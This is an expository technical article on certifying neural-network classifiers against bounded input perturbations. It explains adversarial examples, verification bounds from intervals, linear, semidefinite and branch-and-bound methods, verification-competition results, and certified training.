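# Certified robustness of large neural networks under bounded input perturbations

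## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a computed guarantee that a machine learning model's output keeps a stated property over a whole region of inputs around a given one. For an image classifier, the property is usually that the predicted class does not change, and the region usually contains every image that differs from the original by no more than a fixed amount. The subject grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that a change too small for people to see can make an accurate neural network misclassify an image. Many proposed defenses worked only until somebody wrote a better attack, and certificates are an attempt to end that cycle with a proof. An exact proof takes too much computation on large networks, so most practical methods approximate. Researchers use "approximate" in three different senses, and a user who confuses them will misjudge the guarantee.

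### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and computes a score fᵢ(x) for each class i. Its prediction is the class with the highest score, F(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x). A neural network computes these scores in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every result. Most of the theory here concerns one such function, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is a linear function as long as no unit switches between those two states, but the switching makes the network hard to analyse.

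*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and F(x′) ≠ F(x), where d is a distance measure and ε is small. The paper's first example is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after faint noise is added. The second is a stop sign with a few stickers on it, which people still read easily but networks can misclassify.

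Anyone who has the network's weights can find such inputs with little computation. An early attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the loss L(x, y), which grows as the network does worse on the correct class y. The attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). Later attacks take many small steps instead of one.

All of these are searches, and a search that finds nothing proves only that this search failed. Attackers have broken many published defences by studying each one and adapting to it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded, seven of the nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, and thirteen more from 2018 to 2020. The seven ICLR defences had made the gradient useless to existing attacks without making the network robust. *Dashed Line Defense*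 (2026) reports a more recent case, in which a simple change of tactics by the attacker cut a defence's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%, although its designers had planned for adapted attacks.

### The region, the margin and the proof

To prove anything about untried attacks, one first has to say which altered inputs count. The set of altered inputs that a guarantee covers is its perturbation region. Most work uses a norm ball, which holds every input within distance ε of the original x₀:

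B(x₀, ε) = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}

The norm ‖·‖ determines how distance is measured. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. With only two pixel values, the three balls would be a diamond, a disc and a square. Experiments often use an ℓ∞ ball with ε = 8/255, which lets all colour values change simultaneously, each by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A value of ε means little without its norm. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the corners of that ℓ∞ ball lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from the original image.

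Let y be the class that the network predicts for x₀. The margin at an input x is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

The prediction stays y as long as the margin stays positive. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, therefore treats certification as a minimisation problem, which involves finding the smallest margin in the ball and checking whether it is above zero. An attack gives an upper bound on that minimum, because any input it finds has a margin at least as large. A certificate needs a lower bound, because if a method can show that the margin never drops below some positive number, no attack inside the ball can succeed, whether known or unknown.

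A verifier is a program that tries to produce such proofs. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if, given enough time, it finds a proof or a counterexample in every case. A method that computes only a lower bound on the smallest margin can be sound but incomplete. If the bound is negative, either the network is not robust at that input or the bound is too loose, and the result doesn't show which.

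Unsoundness is by far the worse fault, and the scoring in the field's annual contest reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Incorrect answers are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answers to hard problems in advance. One of the contest's benchmarks, SoundnessBench, therefore includes problems with planted counterexamples that standard attacks have trouble finding, so a verifier that claims to prove robustness on one of these problems has a bug.

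The certified radius of an input is the largest ε for which a method can certify that input. It cannot exceed the distance from the input to the nearest point that the network classifies differently, and that distance cannot exceed the size of the smallest successful perturbation that an attack has found.

### Robust, certifiable, correct

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network trained on heavily altered images may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no practical way to prove it. Conversely, a linear classifier with two classes can be certified exactly even if it isn't robust. Its boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0, so the exact ℓ2 distance from any input x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. This distance is a perfect certificate and is easy to compute, but the classifier is not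 robust if the distances are tiny.

A certificate also doesn't show whether the prediction is right, only how far the input is from the nearest change of class. If a network classifies an image of a lorry as a bird, a certificate at that image guarantees that it will classify every image in the ball as a bird. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which earns a certificate everywhere but is useless. The paper's more practical concern is that an attacker could submit an image that is already adversarial. The wrong label may be stable around that image, and the system would then certify it.

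This objection holds for deployed systems. It is weaker against published test results, where researchers know the true labels and count only the certified inputs that the network classifies correctly.

A label that is correct at the centre of the ball might not be correct everywhere inside it. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) includes a picture of a house that human observers mostly took for a road after changes within the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A classifier that still labelled the changed picture a house would be wrong. The evidence is thin (two pictures, in a paper that defends a disputed method), but the same problem arises in any ball that contains images people would classify differently.

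### Bracketing the true figure

Researchers usually sum up a network's robustness in one number for a whole test set. The number they would like is the true robust accuracy: the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example within ε. Nobody can compute it for a large network, but two other numbers enclose it. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier certifies at ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. For a sound verifier,

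certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example with a small network that reads handwritten digits. An expensive verifier certified 22% of the inputs. When they ran a cheap verifier first and passed only its failures on to the expensive one, the certified share rose to 36% and the running time fell from 156 minutes to 72. The cheap method had caught inputs on which the expensive one failed to converge. The upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%, so the true value lies somewhere between 36% and 48%, and for the 12% of inputs in between there is neither a proof nor a counterexample. (Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", the reverse of the usage here.)

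The 22% and 36% figures are for the same network. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, so a low figure may be due to a weakness in either.

### Why exact answers are expensive

The gap would vanish if a complete verifier could run on every input. The main theoretical obstacle comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which considers whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. Searching for an adversarial example in an ℓ∞ ball is a problem of this form. The input constraints keep each pixel within ε of its original value, and the output constraint requires class j to score at least as high as class y. The paper states that the general problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but an algorithm that solved every instance quickly would also give fast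 solutions to thousands of other problems for which none are known. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

The argument builds a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false meets at least one condition in every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

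1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause's result is 1 if any of its conditions holds and 0 if none does. The results for n clauses add up to n if and only if the assignment satisfies every clause, so a verifier that could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof, and its conclusion stands. For instance, real inputs can take values between 0 and 1, and the device meant to exclude those values did not work. Their version also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of possible on-off patterns of the ReLUs, which can reach 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. Once the pattern is fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The full problem is therefore tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but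 without one it is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, both note that proving no violation exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas a proof of robustness may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

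This result implies that, assuming P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast (running in time polynomial in the size of the problem) on every ReLU network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved under the same assumption that, for the ℓ1 norm, no fast algorithm can guarantee a certified radius within a factor of about ln n of the true distance, where n is the number of neurons. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed under a similar assumption that the worst-case hardness does not depend on very precise weights, since it remains after small random noise is added to all of them.

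These results all concern the worst case, and Soltanalian states that his theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Katz and colleagues also proved properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allows 116 seconds per property. It also includes problems on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these problems allow all 150,528 input values to change.

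The theory also does not rule out fast lower bounds with no guarantee of tightness. On small networks, Weng and colleagues computed lower bounds that were a half to a third of the exact distance, in less than a ten-thousandth of the time. And a developer can choose a network that is easy to certify or accept a weaker guarantee.

### Three meanings of "approximate"

Suppose a network correctly classifies a photograph of a stop sign, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. We want a guarantee over the ℓ2 ball of radius ε = 0.5 around the photograph.

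One way to approximate is to over-approximate the network's outputs by computing a simpler set that contains every output the network can produce on the ball. Verifiers typically do this by bound propagation, which carries ranges of possible values from layer to layer. If "stop sign" has the top score everywhere in that set, the network returns "stop sign" for every image in the ball. This guarantee is deterministic, with no sampling and no chance of being wrong. However, the method is incomplete. The set usually includes outputs that the network never produces, so the method may fail to certify a photograph that is in fact robust. Methods that bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, also give a deterministic guarantee.

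Randomised smoothing instead replaces the original network with a smoothed classifier, which returns the class the network predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier returns "stop sign" for every image in the ball. This guarantee does not cover the original network, which might misclassify an image at distance 0.1 even when the certificate is valid. Because the method estimates class frequencies from a finite sample, it also has a small chance, set in advance by the user (at 0.1%, for example), of issuing a certificate when it should not.

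A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee applies to the original network but does not cover every image in the ball. It might state, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.1% of images drawn at random from the ball get a label other than "stop sign". The confidence, like the failure chance in smoothing, accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample. The 0.1% is the share of images on which the network may fail even if the statement is true. That may be good enough for random sensor noise, but it is a much weaker guarantee against an attacker, who does not draw images at random. Brau and colleagues observe that adversarial perturbations take little computation to find yet rarely turn up by chance.

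The literature's labels for these guarantees can be misleading. Cullen and colleagues call over-approximating methods "exact" to distinguish them from methods whose guarantees hold only with high probability. Li and colleagues class the same methods as incomplete because they do not find the exact minimum margin.

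## Bounding every output a network can produce

Over-approximating verifiers differ mainly in the shape of the set they use to enclose a network's possible outputs. Boxes take the least computation but fit most loosely. Tighter shapes take more computation, and the strongest verifiers also split the problem into pieces and bound each one separately.

A network small enough to check by hand shows what each method gains. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output, which is the margin m:

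a₁ = x₁ + x₂, a₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(a₁), h₂ = ReLU(a₂)

m = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5

At the input (1, 0) both hidden units equal 1, so the margin is 1.5. In an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, x₁ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and x₂ lies between −ε and ε.

The exact answer is easy to find here. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so h₁ + h₂ ≥ a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁ ≥ 2(1 − ε). For ε up to 1, the input (1 − ε, 0) gives h₁ + h₂ = 2(1 − ε), so the smallest margin in the ball is 1.5 − 2ε. The network is therefore robust for every ε below 0.75.

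### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every unit, layer by layer. Suppose the inputs to a layer have ranges with midpoints c and half-widths r. Multiplying by the weight matrix W and adding the bias vector b gives ranges with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately.

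In the example, both a₁ and a₂ range over [1 − 2ε, 1 + 2ε]. For ε up to 0.5 the lower end is not negative, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the bound on the margin is

m ≥ 2(1 − 2ε) − 0.5 = 1.5 − 4ε

This is positive only for ε below 0.375, half the true radius. The radius is smaller because the interval calculation treats the two hidden units as unrelated. a₁ is smallest when x₂ is −ε and a₂ is smallest when x₂ is +ε, so no single input minimizes both, but the calculation assumes both minima at once.

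This error compounds in a deep network because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Interval bounds on an ordinarily trained deep network are usually too loose to certify anything, but a developer can train a network to keep the bounds tight.

### Linear bounds carried backward

The remedy is to track how each unit depends on the inputs. Two groups published essentially the same method for doing this, CROWN in 2018 and DeepPoly in 2019. Both bound each ReLU above and below by straight lines, then work backward from the output, substituting one layer at a time, until they reach a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input.

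The lines depend on the range [L, U] of the value a that enters the ReLU. If L ≥ 0, the unit is always on and h = a exactly. If U ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. Such units are called stable and cause no error. An unstable unit, with L < 0 < U, can switch within the region, and for it the method uses

αa ≤ h ≤ U(a − L) / (U − L)

with a slope α anywhere between 0 and 1. A backward step takes the lower line for a unit that has a positive coefficient in the expression so far, and the upper line for a unit with a negative one.

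In the example both coefficients are +1. With α = 1 for both units, the substitution gives

m ≥ a₁ + a₂ − 0.5 = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5

The x₂ terms cancel, which is the information the intervals discarded. The last step minimises this linear function over the ball. For a function w·x + b on an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the minimum is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁, which here equals 1.5 − 2ε. Linear bounds thus certify every ε below 0.75, the exact radius. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁ and the rest is the same.

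That result depended on a good choice of slope. At ε = 0.6 each unit is unstable, with a range [L, U] of [−0.2, 2.2]. With slopes of 1, the lower bound on the margin is 0.3, which proves robustness. Slopes of 0.5 and 0 give lower bounds of −0.1 and −0.5, which are too low to prove it. CROWN chooses a slope of 1 if U is at least as large as −L and 0 otherwise, which happens to give the best of these three bounds here.

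A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still valid if the search stops early, though it may be looser. The method also adjusts the slopes used to compute the ranges [L, U] of the hidden units, because narrower ranges tighten the bounds at every later step.

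The approach also works for functions other than ReLU. A verifier can enclose any smooth function between two lines on a known range, and current tools do so for sigmoids, trigonometric functions and the softmax inside transformers.

### The triangle, and what it cannot express

The example has so far been kind to linear bounds, because the margin needed only a lower bound on h₁ + h₂. Now suppose the network must also keep h₁ + h₂ below 3.6 when ε = 0.75, perhaps because another class overtakes the predicted one at that value. Both a₁ and a₂ range over [−0.5, 2.5]. Intervals limit each hidden unit to 2.5 and the sum to 5. The upper lines do better:

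h₁ + h₂ ≤ (5/6)(a₁ + 0.5) + (5/6)(a₂ + 0.5) = (5/6)(2x₁ + 1) ≤ 3.75

The true maximum is 3.5, at x₁ = 1.75. The network satisfies the requirement, but the linear bound can't prove it.

No other choice of lines gives a tighter bound. The points (a, h) that satisfy h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and the upper line form a triangle with corners at (−0.5, 0), (0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5). This triangle relaxation is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of ReLU on the range. Backward linear bounds use one lower side of each triangle at a time. A linear programming solver can use all the sides of all the triangles, which takes longer and sometimes gives a tighter bound, but here it also returns 3.75. At the input (1.75, 0), both a₁ and a₂ are 1.75, and the triangles allow each hidden unit to be 1.875 instead of 1.75.

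In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that a large family of existing verifiers, including CROWN, solve or approximate the same problem, in which each unit has its own convex relaxation. They then used more than 22 CPU-years to solve that problem to optimality on networks for small images. Even the optimal solutions closed little of the gap between what verifiers could certify and what attacks could break, so better solvers for the same relaxation would not be enough to close it for those networks.

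What the triangles miss is the relation between units. Each upper line touches the graph of ReLU only at the two ends of the range, so a unit reaches its upper limit only when its a is −0.5 or 2.5. No input in the ball puts both units at an end simultaneously. For instance, a₁ = a₂ = 2.5 would need x₁ = 2.5, well outside the ball. A constraint on both units together can state this:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (5/6)(a₁ + a₂) + 7/12

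The joint constraint holds because its left side is a convex function of the input and its right side is linear, so any violation would show up at a corner of the square of allowed inputs, and the two sides are equal at all four corners. Adding the two separate upper lines gives the same expression with 10/12 in place of 7/12. The joint constraint is therefore lower by 1/4 everywhere, which reduces the bound from 3.75 to the exact value of 3.5.

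Multi-neuron relaxations use constraints like this one. A layer of 1,000 units has almost 500,000 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so a verifier must choose which constraints to compute. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, adds such constraints as cutting planes, which are inequalities that hold for every real behaviour of the network but exclude some behaviours the relaxation allows.

### Semidefinite relaxations

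Another way past the barrier is to describe ReLU with quadratic constraints. The value h = ReLU(a) is the only number satisfying h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h(h − a) = 0. The last equation is quadratic, which makes the problem hard. A semidefinite relaxation collects 1, all the inputs and all the hidden values in a vector v, and introduces a matrix P whose entries stand for the products of pairs of entries of v, so the quadratic equations become linear in the entries of P. For values that the network actually computes, P = vvᵀ. The relaxation replaces this equation with a weaker condition that follows from it, that cᵀPc ≥ 0 for every vector c. The result is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

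In the example, write s for h₁ + h₂ and d for h₁ − h₂. Adding the quadratic equations for the two units and rearranging gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂²

The second square cannot be negative, so s ≤ x₁ + √(x₁² + x₂²), which is at most 1.75 + √3.625 ≈ 3.65. The basic semidefinite relaxation gives this same bound, which is tighter than the 3.75 from the triangles but still above 3.6.

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) used a semidefinite program to certify networks with one hidden layer. Later that year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* introduced one that covers the hidden units of several layers jointly. It also proved that, for networks with random weights, the linear relaxation is looser than the semidefinite one by a factor that grows with the square root of the dimension. This advantage shrinks with depth, however.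 *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the geometry of a single layer to explain why the semidefinite relaxation is generally loose over several layers.

Running time has been the greater obstacle. Most semidefinite verifiers solve a separate problem for each class that might overtake the predicted one, which means 99 problems per image on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, replace these with a single problem. They give every rival class j a variable βⱼ that is 0 or 1, require the variables to add up to 1, and minimise

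f_y − Σⱼ βⱼfⱼ

where f_y is the score of the predicted class. The minimum puts the 1 on the most dangerous rival, so before relaxation it equals the lowest of the separate minima. They also shrink the matrices by removing stable units. Units that are always off vanish, and a linear expression in earlier units replaces each one that is always on. That substitution creates products between distant layers, which the method can only bound, so some tightness goes with the smaller size.

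The results are mixed. On a network with nine layers of 200 units that classifies handwritten digits, the new method certified 71 of 100 images at ε = 0.015, compared with 56 for two earlier semidefinite methods. On a narrower network with 100 units per layer, it certified only 25 of 96, compared with 41 for the others, and took longer. The clearest gain was on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.001. The network classified only 139 of the 1,000 images correctly, but the new method certified 121 of those, taking an average of 35 minutes per image. One earlier method took almost 26 hours and another took 20, though this comparison rests on a single image.

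Boyer and colleagues' method starts with ranges for the hidden units computed by α,β-CROWN, so it builds on linear bounds. They also propose using the method inside branch-and-bound search, which currently relies mostly on bounds that are quick to compute but weak.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem that the verifier cannot resolve into subproblems with tighter bounds. For ReLU networks, the natural split is between the "on" and "off" cases of an unstable unit, since the unit is exactly linear in each.

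The requirement that h₁ + h₂ stay below 3.6 takes two splits. The verifier starts from the linear bound of 3.75 and splits on the first unit:

- If a₁ < 0, then h₁ = 0 and the sum is just h₂, which is at most 2.5. This case is proved.
- If a₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = a₁. The second unit still has its loose upper line, and the bound remains 3.75, so the verifier splits this case again.
  - If a₂ < 0, then h₂ = 0 and the sum is at most 2.5.
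  - If a₂ ≥ 0, the sum is exactly a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 3.5.

The largest of the three final bounds is 3.5, which equals the true maximum, so the proof is complete. The first split alone did not lower the overall bound. This is common in practice, and much research goes into predicting which unit to split next.

Each case also comes with a condition on the input that can tighten the bound further. In the case a₁ ≥ 0 and a₂ < 0, the bound of 2.5 ignored the second condition. Because a₂ is negative there, subtracting β times a₂ for any β ≥ 0 can only raise the expression, so

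h₁ + h₂ ≤ a₁ − βa₂ = (1 − β)x₁ + (1 + β)x₂

With β = 1 this is 2x₂, which is at most 1.5, the exact limit for that case. β-CROWN builds such terms into the backward pass and tunes β along with the slopes α. A verifier can then bound thousands of subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) without calling a linear programming solver for each.

Verifiers can also split the input region. Cutting the example's square along x₂ = 0 makes one of the two units stable in each half and lowers the linear bound from 3.75 to 3.67. Further cuts would bring it closer to 3.5. Input splitting works well for a controller with five inputs but badly for an image with thousands of pixels, so tools such as PyRAT split inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones.

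Once a verifier has fixed every unstable unit as active or inactive, the remaining problem is a linear program. Branch and bound on ReLUs is therefore complete, apart from rounding errors in its implementation. In the worst case, it must solve 2ᵘ subproblems for u unstable units, as the hardness results suggest.

### Time and memory

For a network with K layers of n units each, interval propagation takes about 2Kn² multiplications, roughly twice the work of an ordinary prediction. Linear bounds need a range for every hidden unit, and each range needs its own backward pass, for a total of about K²n³ multiplications. For ten layers of 1,000 units, interval propagation takes about 20 million multiplications and linear bounds take about 100 billion. A modern GPU can do the larger calculation in seconds or less, but the number of multiplications grows eightfold whenever the width doubles.

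| Method | Upper bound on h₁ + h₂ at ε = 0.75 | Cost for K layers of n units |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 5 | about 2Kn² multiplications |
| Linear bounds | 3.75 | about K²n³ multiplications |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 3.65 | a matrix of about 4n² entries per pair of adjacent layers, and a slow solver |
| Linear bounds with a joint constraint | 3.5 | linear bounds, plus the search for useful constraints |
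| Branch and bound | 3.5 | linear bounds, repeated for up to 2ᵘ subproblems |

A verifier can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Interval bounds need two numbers per unit, whereas linear bounds need a coefficient for every pair of units they connect. The first layer of the image classifier VGG-16 has 3.2 million units and 150,528 inputs, so a full table of coefficients between them would take up about 1.9 terabytes. The GPU that most tools used in the 2026 competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. Verifiers save memory by processing units in batches and by storing only the non-zero coefficients. In early convolutional layers, most coefficients are zero because each unit depends on only a small patch of the image.

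For branch and bound, the number of unstable units matters more than the number of parameters. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable units. The rewriting doesn't change whether the property being verified holds, but it makes a proof harder to find.

### The verification competition

The best evidence on what these methods can do comes from VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verification contest. Each problem consists of a network, a property to verify and a time limit, and the time limits within one benchmark normally total at most six hours. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. They scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and give no bonus for speed. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the rest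 form an extended track.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. The winner settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 by proof and the rest by counterexample.

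The 2026 contest was larger, with thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the regular track. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. PyRAT was third and NeuralSAT fourth. α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks show how little the size of a network says about its difficulty:

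| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT puzzles written as networks | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
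| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| Image generators with a checking network | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 20 of 21 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their verification problems unsolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The image generators are large but have only five inputs to vary. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, a far smaller region than a ball over the whole image.

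These shares also do not measure certified accuracy. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already certify, to keep the problems challenging. In some other benchmarks, the designers chose problems to suit the time limits.

One entry, SuperSimple, shows how much splitting contributes. It runs a standard attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The filtering exaggerates the difference, since SuperSimple could prove nothing on the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems. On the collision-avoidance networks, which were not filtered, it proved 54 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 139. Splitting added almost nothing on a set of malware classifiers, where SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

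Even with larger time limits, some runs end without an answer. For another 2026 benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 runs ended without an answer. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the share without an answer was 6.6% for a seven-layer network and 14.3% for a wider version. These shares are large enough that the verifier cannot show which of the two networks is more robust. The certified accuracies were 66.0% for the narrower network and 60.3% for the wider one, but they would be 72.6% and 74.6% if every unanswered image turned out to be robust.

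## Training networks so that they can be certified

The six classifiers in that last benchmark could be certified because of how Kaulen trained them. A verifier can usually certify almost nothing on a network of similar size with ordinary training. Adversarial training makes a network much harder to attack but barely easier to certify. Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the loss it minimises.

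### Why robust networks resist proof

Adversarial training attacks each training image and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked image correctly. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many steps and returns to the ball of allowed perturbations whenever a step leaves it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the network classified 72% of the test images correctly under attack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on ten in a row about once in 18 tries, so the true rate may be well above zero, but chance cannot explain the gap from 72%.

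One reason networks are hard to certify is that the intervals grow from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, measured growth factors between 10 and 100 for most linear layers, while a ReLU layer often only halves the width. The other reason is unstable units, each of which may force the verifier to split the problem into cases. On handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues found about three times as many unstable units after adversarial training as after training with interval bounds. Adversarial training relies on attacks, which test single points, so it doesn't directly limit interval growth or the number of unstable units.

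Attacks can also miss adversarial examples. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight for which 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts found no misclassified perturbation. An exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network classified as a two.

### The interval-bound loss

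Ideally, training would choose the weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

min_θ E[ max L(x′, y) over x′ in B(x, ε) ]

Nobody can compute the inner maximum (the highest loss under any allowed perturbation) for a large network. Adversarial training replaces this maximum with the loss at the attacked image, which is a lower bound, while certified training replaces it with an upper bound.

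Gowal and colleagues get theirs from interval bound propagation. They build a list of worst-case scores ẑ, which takes the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class, and compute the usual loss from it:

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(ẑⱼ − ẑ_y))

Minimising this loss changes the network until the intervals fit it more closely.

As an example, let the weight on x₂ in the previous section's two-unit network be w instead of 1, so that a₁ = x₁ + wx₂ and a₂ = x₁ − wx₂. At the input (1, 0) with ε = 0.4, the true smallest margin is 0.7 for every w between 0 and 1. The interval bound is 1.5 − 2(1 + w)ε, which is −0.1 at w = 1 and 0.7 at w = 0. Adversarial training on this input does not change w, because w does not affect the worst case. Interval training shrinks w to zero, where the bound is exact.

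Setting w = 0 can make the network misclassify other inputs. At (0, 1), the margin falls from 0.5 to −0.5, which is an error if that input belongs to the same class. Interval training removes weights that loosen the bound even when they carry useful information, which is why its networks lose so much accuracy on unaltered images.

Training on the full region from the start is also unstable, so Gowal and colleagues introduced it gradually:

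loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss at radius ε)

The radius ε starts at 0, where the two losses are equal, and rises slowly to its target while κ falls from 1 to ½. Training with this schedule raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 21.8% to 32.0%. Later researchers shortened the schedule by choosing initial weights that keep the intervals from growing from layer to layer.

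### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Training with tighter bounds can give worse results than training with looser ones. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on handwritten digits with five kinds of bound, at ε = 0.3, and the loosest bound gave the best result. They also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse, because it certifies everything the looser one does. The worse results with tighter bounds must therefore come from the search for good weights.

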